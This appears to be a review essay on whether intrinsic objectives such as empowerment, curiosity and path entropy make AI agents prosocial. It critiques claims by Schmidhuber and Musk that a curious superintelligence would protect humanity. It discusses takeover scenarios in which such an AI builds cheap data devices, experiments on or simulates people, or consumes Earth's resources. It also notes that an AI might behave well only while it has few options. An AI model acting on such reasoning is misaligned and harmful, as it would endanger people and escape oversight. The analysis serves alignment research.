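# Do Intrinsic Motivation Objectives Such as Empowerment and Curiosity Produce Prosocial Agents?

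## Intrinsic objectives and what counts as prosocial

An intrinsic objective is a rule for scoring an artificial agent's behaviour without reference to a particular task. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer usually picks a task and rewards progress on it, such as points scored in a game, apples collected or distance walked. These rewards are extrinsic. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own relation to its world, such as how much it can influence, how fast it is learning or how varied its behaviour is. The term comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means the tendency of intelligent creatures to explore and learn without outside reward, as Kiefer explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025).

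How such an agent would treat others matters because human values are hard to write down as a reward, and a slightly wrong reward can have very bad results. If a task-free objective reliably led to decent treatment of others, nobody would have to specify human values. Researchers disagree about whether one would. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has forecast that a curious AI would want to protect people, while *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on training assistants, warns in passing that intrinsic objectives may lead to antisocial behaviour around people. The answer depends largely on which objective is meant and what counts as treating others well.

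### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, and they know this without having a bottle to open or imagining their whole lives with and without it. Having options seems to be valuable in itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned this idea into a formula in 2005. They wanted a quantity that an agent could compute from local knowledge, for any body in any world, without reference to a particular goal.

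The formula rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, in bits: a fair coin has one bit of it and a two-headed coin has none. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it,

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

Kiefer interprets the two terms as variety and control. $H(S')$ is large when many outcomes are possible, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. So the difference is large only if many outcomes are possible and the agent's choice determines which one occurs.

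Engineers use the word channel for anything that turns an input into a possibly garbled output. A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing inputs can achieve. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the input and its own later state as the output, as though the agent were sending messages to its future self:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s).$$

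For longer horizons, $A$ stands for a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ for the state at the end of it.

Suppose, for example, that a robot on a grid can step north, east, south or west, or stay put, and that nothing in the world is random. Its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states it can reach. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different cells, which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of one-step empowerment. In a dead end, three of the four directions are wall, and walking into a wall has the same result as staying put. Only two outcomes remain, which gives 1 bit. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 10-by-10 maze in which five-step empowerment runs from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from about 11 reachable cells to about 46. A robot that moves toward higher empowerment ends up in the well-connected middle of the maze.

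Two settings that the designer chooses, the horizon and the sensor, can change the whole empowerment map. The horizon is how many steps ahead the robot looks. In a 10-by-10 world without cut-off regions, a robot that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so all cells score $\log_2 100$ and the objective gives the robot no reason to prefer one cell over another. The sensor determines which parts of the future state count as output. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes it as a matrix that selects components of the state. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a pushable box in the centre. If the sensor registers the box, empowerment is highest next to it, because pushing the box creates new distinguishable outcomes. If the sensor leaves out the box, all cells have the same empowerment, although the robot can still push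 the box. Another agent in the grid would enter the calculation in the same way as the box, which matters when interpreting reports that an empowerment maximiser takes an interest in its neighbours.

The maximum in the formula also matters. If the robot in the dead end picks among its five actions at random, it leaves one time in five, and the mutual information between action and outcome is 0.72 bits. Reaching the full bit requires leaving half the time. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, in which 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing uniformly gives about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), while the capacity is 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the agent can reach only two different states.

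Leave out the maximisation, and use whatever behaviour the agent actually follows, and the result is effective empowerment:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(A;S' \mid s) \le \mathfrak{E}(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A robot that always walks straight out of the dead end has an effective empowerment of zero there, since its action was never in doubt. The names in this area are a mess. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "on-policy empowerment" for much the same thing, and Capdepuy, who drew the distinction earlier, called it "actualized". Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, show that the difference affects behaviour. On a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that seeks states of high empowerment goes up and stays at the top, where every route is open. An agent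 that maximises effective empowerment heads down, by a different route for each of the skills it has learned.

Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate, because samples of ordinary behaviour are enough. But it can miss the loss of options a person doesn't currently use. If someone in a hall with ten doors only ever uses two of them, equally often, an assistant that locks the other eight leaves their effective empowerment at 1 bit but cuts their empowerment from 3.32 bits to 1. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the focus on current behaviour as an advantage, because the assistant then helps people towards states they want to reach and doesn't waste effort on other states. That is a fair point as long as the person's habits reflect their wishes.

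### Curiosity and compression progress

A curiosity reward depends on the agent's model of the world, where empowerment depends on its power over the world. The oldest version, from 1990, pays the agent for being wrong. If the model predicts $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and the agent then observes $s_{t+1}$, the reward is the size of the error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) popularized a modern form of the curiosity objective. Its agent predicts learned features of the image instead of raw pixels, and it got through a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros* with no reward from the game.

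In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed paying for improvement instead. Let $e(\theta)$ be the error that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on a transition the agent has just seen. Learning progress is the drop in that error after the model trains on it:

$$r_t = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1}).$$

Compression progress extends this to everything the agent remembers. In Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent stores its entire history $h$ and keeps trying to find a shorter description of it. With $L(h;\theta)$ for the number of bits that the current compressor needs,

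$$r_t = L(h;\theta_{\text{old}}) - L(h;\theta_{\text{new}}),$$

so the reward is the number of bits saved. Both terms refer to the same data, and this is the important detail: the agent earns nothing merely because new observations happen to be simple. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, uses a more practical variant that compares an older and a newer model on a recent window of experience. Newton's law of gravity is Schmidhuber's example of a large saving, since one short rule shortens the description of every falling apple on record.

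The error reward and the improvement reward differ when an agent watches a screen of random noise. Suppose each pixel turns black or white by a coin flip. Even the best possible model, which predicts one half for every pixel, is always wrong, so the error reward never runs out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that when transitions are random, even a perfect model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, so the agent will look for the most random thing available. In the same paper's experiment with a television in a maze, where the agent could change the channel, learning slowed drastically. The agent gets no improvement reward from the noise, because it can't get better at predicting coin flips. Schmidhuber considers a noisy screen as boring as a dark room, since the noise can't be compressed and the dark room already is.

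*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares agents rewarded for prediction error and for learning progress on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows fresh noise at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the prediction-error agent had spent nearly all its time in the noise, and its model's average error on the learnable half was 7.11. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the model had learned essentially nothing. The learning-progress agent's error was 2.94, but an agent that moved at random reached 2.35. Random movement is a strong baseline on an open grid, and the learning-progress reward is noisy because it estimates one-step improvement from a single sample. Still, the reward that is right in theory did worse than no reward, which is a reason to be careful about predicting an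 agent's behaviour from its reward formula alone.

People are also hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues list other agents, along with moving shadows and leaves in the wind, among the sources of unpredictability that can trap a curious agent. To avoid this, they keep only the features of the world that the agent can control or that can affect it. This is meant to stop the agent from being curious about a passer-by who has no effect on it.

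### Path entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to keep their own future varied. Under this maximum occupancy principle, an agent maximises the entropy of its future path of actions and states:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

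The weight $\alpha$ applies to variety in the agent's actions and $\beta$ to unpredictability in their results. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. The agent avoids dying even without a reward for staying alive, because a dead agent has one action forever and therefore zero entropy. In a world of four rooms with food in the corners, it goes straight to the food when its energy is low and otherwise wanders everywhere. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot see the full state of their world, and finds a similar alternation between eating and exploring.

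People often mention path entropy and empowerment together, but the two differ in how they value noise. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains about an action's outcome, while path entropy adds it whenever $\beta$ is above zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped around regardless of the action it took. Raising $\beta$ drew the agent into that room, but raising $\gamma$ drew it back out, because an agent that plans far enough ahead needs to be able to reach food.

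### Three tests of prosocial behaviour

"Prosocial" can mean at least three things that come apart in practice, and each needs its own test.

An agent cooperates if it takes the action that is better for the group even though defecting would earn it a higher reward. The standard setting is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. If players have nothing to gain by defecting, good joint results may only mean that they are competent.

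An agent avoids harm if others end up no worse off than they would have been under a specified reference policy, such as the agent standing still. If empowerment is the measure, a person is disempowered when their empowerment falls below its level under that policy. The test has to include bystanders, people whom an assistant affects but does not serve, because an assistant can help its user while harming others.

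Helping that requires a sacrifice is the hardest test to define. If the sacrifice means a lower score on the agent's own objective, a successful maximiser never makes it, however kind it looks, because it always does what scores best. The experimenter therefore has to define the sacrifice beforehand as a loss of energy, task reward, or the agent's own options.

All three tests depend on the difference between a motive to benefit someone and a benefit that comes as a by-product. Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, give a clear example of a by-product. Their agent acts in a 3 by 3 by 10 block world inspired by *Minecraft*. At each step, it takes whichever of its 12 actions leads to the highest estimated 15-step empowerment. After about 100 steps, it has built something like a staircase, which gives it access to the upper levels. If a similar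 agent then replaced it, the new agent would have the staircase and the empowerment that comes with it. Salge and Polani suggest that a group of such agents might jointly improve their world like insects building a hive, though they simulated only one agent.

Nothing in that agent's objective refers to the newcomer. The newcomer benefits because the two have the same body and the same use for stairs, and because the builder is gone. If a second agent needed those blocks where they lay, the builder would still take them. This suggests a general test, which is to change the situation so that the two agents' interests conflict and see whether the good behaviour continues. The curious *Pong* players in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, which learned to keep rallies going when both sides received curiosity rewards, look cooperative in the same limited sense.

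### Where the other agent sits

Whether good behaviour can survive that check depends largely on where the other agent appears in the formula.

In a self-directed objective the other agent is part of the environment. Empowerment, curiosity and path entropy are all self-directed in their basic form. Mathematically, the other's behaviour gets averaged into the channel. With $b$ for the other agent's action,

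$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{other}}(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

which is how Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, treat a robot's action when they compute a person's empowerment. Another agent can therefore widen the channel, narrow it or add noise to it, and it matters to a self-directed maximiser in no other way.

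An other-directed objective has someone else's options as its target. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* the robot maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^{H}_t; s^{+} \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the human's action and $s^+$ a state some random number of steps later. The robot's own options appear nowhere in this. Some researchers would replace the person's empowerment with a capability-based measure, which asks how likely the person would be to attain each of many possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove inequalities that connect the two and do not claim that either is a safe objective by itself.

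Objectives that maximise an agent's own empowerment are easily confused in the literature with those that maximise a person's, because both use the word empowerment and often the same equation with different subscripts. A finding that robots help when they maximise a person's empowerment is not evidence about robots that maximise their own. If anything, it shows how robots behave when a designer has already decided that the person matters.

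In the third arrangement, coupling, the agent still maximises something of its own, but that quantity depends partly on another's state through a built-in link, which can be easy to miss. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulate an agent with a pet behind a fence, which the agent can open or close with a lever. With $\beta = 0$, the fence is open about half the time and the pet mostly stays on its own side. With $\beta = 1$, equal to $\alpha$, the fence is open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of the variety in its own actions that it could have by continuing to play with the lever.

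By the test above, this does count as helping at a sacrifice, because the agent gives up action entropy to free the pet. But the designers included the pet's location in the agent's state, so the pet's freedom raises the agent's own score. The pet's random movement also contributes. The $\beta$ term that leads the agent to open the fence also draws it into a noisy room, and a pet that wanted to sit quietly in a corner would add very little to that term. The simulation shows that an agent can free a pet when its state includes the pet's location and its objective rewards unpredictability, but not that path entropy makes agents altruistic.

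### What each kind of evidence can establish

An informal argument can identify a possible mechanism, for example that a curious agent has reason to preserve interesting things, and the assumptions behind it, but not how strong the effect is compared with others that push the opposite way. Since the claim at issue is that these objectives *reliably* lead to good treatment, a single convincing counterexample counts against it more than a plausible mechanism counts in its favor.

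*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon, a person's effective empowerment gives a lower bound on their expected reward. This result depends on the assumption that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Ji and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for an agent adapting to new tasks, but they also prove that it can fail completely when the distribution of rewards is lopsided.

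Researchers can often compute an objective exactly in a small simulated world, so the behaviour they see comes from the objective and not from flaws in a learning algorithm. Such simulations can show that a behaviour is possible, but they don't establish how often it would occur, because the modeller chose the sensor, the horizon, the weights and the shape of the room. The fence and the box both show how much the results depend on such choices.

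Training experiments add a learning process, which can fail. This makes them closer to how people would build a real system but harder to interpret, because bad behaviour may come from a flawed objective or from a failure to optimise it. Many of these experiments also combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, so researchers must compare the agents with others trained on the extrinsic reward alone to isolate the intrinsic reward's effect. Only studies with people can show whether an increase in someone's computed options feels like help to them.

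## The argument that a curious AI would protect people

The best-known argument that an intrinsic objective would make AI safe for people is about curiosity. It goes roughly like this:

1. People and their societies produce unusually rich data, full of patterns that an observer can learn.
2. A curious AI prefers the data it can learn most from.
3. The best way to keep getting data from people is to let them live and flourish.
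4. So a curious AI will preserve people and let them flourish.

The argument depends on the claim that flourishing people are the best source of data, which advocates rarely spell out. A curious AI's objective is its own learning, so people are safe only as long as it can learn more from them than from whatever it could replace them with.

### Schmidhuber's forecast

Schmidhuber presented his theory of curiosity at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The New Atlantis (2009) live-blogged the talk and reported his claim that both science and art are about finding ways to compress more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was in the audience, recalls in MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016) that Schmidhuber also offered compression as the one goal to program into an AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reconstruct the reasoning in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from the online supplement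 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: an AI that looks for simple explanations would have some taste for science and art, and since people produce both, it would see them as interesting and useful allies.

That summary comes from opponents, and Schmidhuber himself promises less in interviews. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicts that AIs will be curious scientists, fascinated at first by life and by their own origins in human civilization. They will want to understand both completely. "Once they understand it, they lose interest", he says, and other AIs will then be their most interesting sources of information. He expects this lack of interest to give people a sort of protection in the long run. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he similarly told the consulting firm BCG that most beings are mostly interested in their own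 kind, and that people don't kill off the ants just because people are smarter.

This is a different and weaker argument, because indifference protects only those who aren't in the way. Ants as a group have survived people very well, but builders still destroy anthills without checking for them. Schmidhuber says that AIs will need matter and energy to compute and to build robots, and he finds it inconceivable that they won't expand. He is reassured that most of the resources are away from Earth, since the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than Earth does. But that reassurance doesn't depend on curiosity, because an AI with any other goal would have the same reason to go to space and the same reason to use up Earth's resources on the way.

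### Musk's "maximally curious" AI

Elon Musk has made this argument since July 2023, when he launched xAI, the company behind the Grok models. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids together probably wouldn't interest it as much. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) also quotes him arguing that this approach is better than programming morality explicitly, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

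*Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that, at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. That November he told the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity are the three most important things for an AI to value. In The Singju Post's transcript, he argues that wiping people out would be less interesting than watching "the continuation, if not the prosperity of humanity". As the phrase "if not" suggests, an AI could want people to continue without caring whether they do well.

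Musk gave his fullest version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious about everything in it, including where humanity will go. He said that getting rid of people would free up resources for only slightly more robots and would destroy the information associated with humanity. He doesn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he grants that "these things are only probabilities". When Patel objected that humans aren't expanding the chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that humans have set up protected zones for them.

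His later statements in 2026 are more fatalistic. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that in July he advised people to "enjoy the ride". In an interview with Walter Isaacson, recorded in August and broadcast in October, he said that people may no longer be in control once AI is far more intelligent than they are. AI may then look at people the way people look at chimpanzees, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). A chimpanzee reserve is an odd model of flourishing. It also exists because some people care about chimpanzees, and the argument was supposed to work without that motive.

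Musk usually compares people with rocks. A maximiser would compare them with everything else it could make from the same resources, which is a much harder test. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and adds that Musk conflates two goals, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. If the AI only wants answers, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to settle when the answer is "nowhere". In a similar example from Alexander, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system empties the solar system, because there would then be no atoms left to locate.

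An AI rewarded for having a short description of the world would get more reward from a simpler world. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this problem by rewarding compression progress, the number of bits that learning saves. An empty universe would give such an AI no reward, because there would be nothing left to learn. So compression progress is the more charitable reading of "curious".

### Exhaustion

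Even on that reading, the agent gets reward from a source only while it is still learning from that source. Schmidhuber wrote in 2008 that data becomes "temporarily interesting" as an observer finds a better way to compress it. An AI that already knows how a kind of event works gets almost no reward from the hundredth example.

How soon should an agent give up on a source? Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study this mathematically. They treat the agent's data as a string of bits and ask how much shorter its description becomes as the agent tries more complex models. A breakthrough is a model that shortens the description by more than the model itself adds. Let $\hat m$ be the complexity, in bits, of the model at the last breakthrough, and $t$ the complexity the agent has searched up to since. Under two standard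 assumptions about what kinds of data the world contains, the chance of another breakthrough is

$$p(\text{another breakthrough}) \approx 2^{-(t-\hat m)},$$

up to a factor that depends on the length of the data. Every further bit of searching without success halves the chance, so ten more bits cut it about a thousandfold. The theorem concerns randomly drawn strings and idealised searches that no physical computer could complete, so it doesn't predict when an AI would tire of people. But it does give a curious agent a reason to move on from a subject that has stopped producing insights.

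The natural reply is that human culture never stops producing novelty. People invent new mathematics, music and institutions, and they would react in new ways to the AI itself. But this helps only if the novelty is learnable and new to the AI. If an AI understood people so well that whatever it still failed to predict was noise, watching them would teach it no more than watching a screen of random pixels. It might also have worked out most of what people would invent in advance. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that what yields learning progress for a human need not yield any for an artificial learner.

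Their mathematics allows for the reply in some cases. For any possible pattern of breakthroughs, including very late ones, some data follows it closely, though such data is rare. An agent with good reason to think that human history is "deep", meaning that much longer computation keeps turning up shorter descriptions of it, could sensibly go on studying it. But depth is a property of data the agent already has. An AI that expects to keep finding patterns in the human record for a million years has a reason to keep the record and think about it for longer, and it doesn't need any more people to do that.

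### A cheaper source than people

Yudkowsky raised a more damaging objection in the question period after the 2009 talk. He said the way to maximise compression progress is to build a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s with a cryptographic key and then reveals the key. Before the key is revealed, the stream looks random and the agent has to store every bit. Afterwards, the agent can replace the whole stream with the key and a short rule. Yudkowsky and Soares give a variant in which a simple "seed" generates complicated observations and the device later reveals the seed. The device has to choose the key or seed itself and hide it at first, because an agent that already knew it could compress the stream from the start and would make no progress.

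The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people and one device each send the agent a billion bits of observations a day. The agent already knows a good deal about people, so it can compress their data tenfold before it learns anything new.

| Per day (invented numbers) | 1,000 people | One seed device |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 1,000,000,000 bits | 1,000,000,000 bits |
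| Description before learning | 100,000,000 bits | 1,000,000,000 bits |
| Description after learning | 99,000,000 bits | 256 bits (the key) |
| Compression progress | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000,000 bits |
| Resources used | 1,000,000 units | 100 units |
| Progress per unit of resources | 1 bit | about 10,000,000 bits |

The table leaves out the rule for decrypting the stream, which the agent has to describe only once. The ten-million-fold gap is as arbitrary as the inputs, but the device's advantage doesn't depend on these exact values. Suppose that the agent starts with no data and can always store a new observation $o_t$ as it is, at a cost of at most $|o_t|$ bits. Learning can only remove bits that observation has put there, so over the agent's whole life

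$$\sum_t r_t \le \sum_t |o_t| - L_{\text{final}}.$$

Total progress can never exceed one bit per bit observed, and the device comes within 256 bits of that limit every day. Even if learning removed all 100,000,000 bits that the people's data takes up in the table, the people would yield only 100 bits per unit of resources, or one hundred-thousandth of the device's yield. To compete, people would have to use about as few resources per observed bit as a random number generator does.

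Musk's point about the few extra robots is the best economic reply. An AI with the whole solar system to work with would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth. But if the objective simply adds up progress, a maximiser puts each unit of matter and energy to its best use, however much it has elsewhere. Sparing Earth would make sense if the thousandth device were worth much less to the agent than the first, so the objective would have to reward variety among sources of progress. Musk suggests something similar when he tells Patel that scope matters as well as scale and that many copies of the same robot are boring. Patel answers that the AI could make a million different varieties of robots, and Mowshowitz asks why it wouldn't. A reward for variety stops the agent from building one device over and over, but it doesn't favour people over other sources of variety.

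Another reply is to redefine progress so that the agent earns a reward only for regularities in the outside world, not for puzzles it has set itself. That would block the device if anyone could tell the two apart. But experimenters also create the situations they study, and nobody would want a curious scientist to ignore data from its own particle accelerator. Schmidhuber's theory counts creating regular data as curiosity, along with discovering it. The learning system that Herrmann and Schmidhuber have in mind makes its own "novel artifacts" to learn from, because it is meant to run without people supplying the material.

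Their paper contains a more promising idea. Some data is compressible only within itself, while other data also shortens the description of what the agent has already stored, and they consider this relational kind the most interesting. The device would still be a source of reward if a designer rewarded only relational data. A day's encrypted stream has some trouble qualifying, since it fits with nothing else, but the key qualifies easily because the stream is already in the agent's memory and the key makes its description vastly shorter. Preferring sources with recent breakthroughs doesn't help either, because the device produces one every night.

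Rewarding the agent for getting better at a fixed set of outside problems would defeat the device, since a key that decrypts one stream is useless for predicting the weather. But the designer would have to choose those problems, and curiosity was supposed to make it unnecessary to specify what matters. The agent would have a reason to study people only if the problems included predicting them, and only until it could do so.

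The seed device does assume an agent able and free to build such things. A weaker curious AI, limited to the data its developers supply, might find people the best available source of information and treat them well for years. Yudkowsky's talk for MIRI warns that an AI that behaves well while it has few options may behave differently once it can find better ones, so its early good behavior is weak evidence of how it will act later.

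Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with an experiment from the late 1970s, in which Michael Wade and colleagues selected groups of beetles for low population growth. Biologists had once hoped that such selection would produce animals that eat with restraint. Instead, the beetles laid eggs less well, took longer to mature or became cannibals that preferred larvae. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the idea of non-human optimisers producing humane results "has been tested, and found wanting". One beetle experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, and natural selection is a very different process from an AI making plans, but the arithmetic of the device supports their case without the experiment.

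### Interest is not welfare

Even if people remained the best source of interest for a curious AI, they might not be safe. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Scientists have made colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

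None of the repairs to the curiosity reward in the previous section answers this objection. They change which data the agent wants, but they don't add a term for what the people it studies feel or want. One reply is that interference spoils the data, as it does for a field biologist studying wild animals. That would give the AI a reason to leave some people alone if it wanted to know how people live undisturbed, but it would have as much reason to want to know how they behave when disturbed. The reply works only if the undisturbed data would be worth more than the results of any experiment, for everyone, indefinitely. Even then, the AI would be leaving people alone rather than protecting them, just as a field biologist doesn't step in when the animals starve.

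An AI may also need few people, or none. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. Where a simple simulation would do, it might use something like the citizens of the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. The details are playful, but the point is serious. People share most of their biology and much of their psychology, so the AI would learn less from each additional person and would have reason to study only a sample.

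The best answer is that a society can't be sampled in this way. Its future may depend on so many small events that nobody could find out what happens next without letting it happen. This would protect people only if an accurate simulation took more resources than the real society, and a rough one missed what the AI wants to know. Both conditions might well hold for some time. Even then, the society would be protected but not necessarily the people in it, because societies can survive wars and famines that kill many of their members.

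### Seeking information without being curious

So far we have assumed that the AI is curious. A more hopeful version of the argument is that nobody needs to design the curiosity, because any sufficiently intelligent AI would have it. On this view, an AI couldn't learn about the world without taking an interest in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the same supplement. The choice between delighting in discovery and never investigating anything is a false one, they argue, because an agent can look for information when it expects to use it. The standard name for what this is worth is the value of information. For an agent with goals $U$ that can make an observation $o$ before choosing an action $a$, it is

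$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a],$$

the expected result of deciding with the observation minus the expected result of deciding without it. Take an odd patch of ground with a 5% chance of holding treasure worth 100 units, where digging costs 10 (these numbers are also invented). Digging blindly loses 5 units on average, so the agent would leave the patch alone. If a survey could reveal whether the treasure is there, the agent would dig only when it was, and would gain 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 units on average. It should pay up to 4.5 units for the survey and no more. An observer might call the agent curious about the patch, but it would lose interest the moment the answer could no longer affect what it does.

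Human curiosity also leads to benefits that no one could have calculated. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could pursue such benefits without enjoying discovery, by learning from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be useful and making it a policy to spend some time on them. They compare giving such an agent a joy in discovery to giving a person a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't help the person get anywhere, and it might distract them.

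They think a superintelligence would most likely get the benefits of curiosity by calculating the value of information, though they say this isn't guaranteed. An AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own drives around information. They are more confident that such drives wouldn't closely resemble human curiosity. An earlier essay, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, points out that curious behaviour can be useful without anyone valuing curiosity for its own sake. A commenter there grants that a superintelligence could explore through planning alone, but argues that in practice a system has to become superintelligent first, and a curiosity drive is a very effective aid to learning along the way. Another replies that AIs may need much less curiosity than animals do, because they can pool experience across many copies and learn from huge archives of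 human data.

The commenter who expects AIs to have curiosity drives may be right, since curiosity rewards help some agents learn. That would restore the premise that an AI is curious, but it would not answer the objections about devices, experiments and samples. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI would seek information only for its usefulness, people would be even worse off. The AI would stop valuing data about them once no fact about them could change its plans, even if there were plenty left to learn.

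### Whether any existing model tests the argument

Musk proposes to instil curiosity deliberately, but Alexander doubts that current training methods can do this. If developers reward every action that looks curious, the AI may uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune, yet have learned any of the many goals that fit those actions. For example, it might be curious only about things that already exist, and so forbid people to have children because they would complicate what it is trying to understand. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and order it to stop if it began vivisecting people.

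There is no public evidence that xAI or any other company has trained a widely used model with curiosity as its objective. When Patel asked how xAI would make Grok truth-seeking and keep it from cheating on its training tasks, Musk talked about testing designs against the laws of physics and building tools to trace errors to the stage of training that caused them. A reward for designing a rocket part that works is extrinsic. Musk also said he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness, an instruction about people that would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough. xAI's mission statement, "Understand the universe," is not a reward function. Grok's treatment of its users, good or bad, is therefore no evidence about how an AI driven by curiosity would treat people.

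## The theory of agents that maximise their own empowerment

An agent that maximises its own empowerment tries to keep as many distinguishable futures as possible within reach of its own actions. The curiosity argument depends on people staying interesting, but this agent doesn't need them to be, because it isn't trying to learn from them. Other people matter to it only if they add to those futures or get in the way. Some researchers hope that a group of such agents would improve the world for one another, but under the theory they would also have many reasons to fight over it.

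### What a builder leaves behind

The hopeful case starts with the staircase that Salge and Polani's agent built in its block world. They claim that a replacement agent would inherit the builder's gain in empowerment. They didn't simulate this, but it follows from the definition of empowerment, which depends only on the current state of the world and on what the agent's body can do there.

The expected "common benefit" for a whole group doesn't follow in the same way, because neighbours acting at the same time would use the same blocks and obstruct the same corridors. When the world starts out full of earth, the agent tunnels through it by taking and destroying blocks. This helps a neighbour who wants to get through but harms one who wanted the blocks.

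Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, ran a fuller set of experiments, again with a single agent. In one, a stream of lava cuts the agent off from most of its world. The agent usually picks up an earth block, places it over the stream and walks across. It chooses only the best next move, but each step along the way happens to raise its empowerment, so it builds a bridge without planning to. The agent also avoids the lava without any penalty for dying, because a dead agent can't influence anything.

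In another experiment, lava spreads across the world, and in about 50 trials the agent never touched it. Its survival strategies would have protected a neighbour to very different degrees. Most often it put down a block and stood on it, and sometimes this island was a single block with no room for anyone else. The next most common solution was to dig a cave, close the roof and tunnel outwards. Sometimes the agent stopped the lava with a dam and a trench, which would have saved anyone else on the dry side. The strategy it used depended on random sampling and the blocks it had already moved. A neighbour's safety would have influenced the choice only through its effect on the agent's own options.

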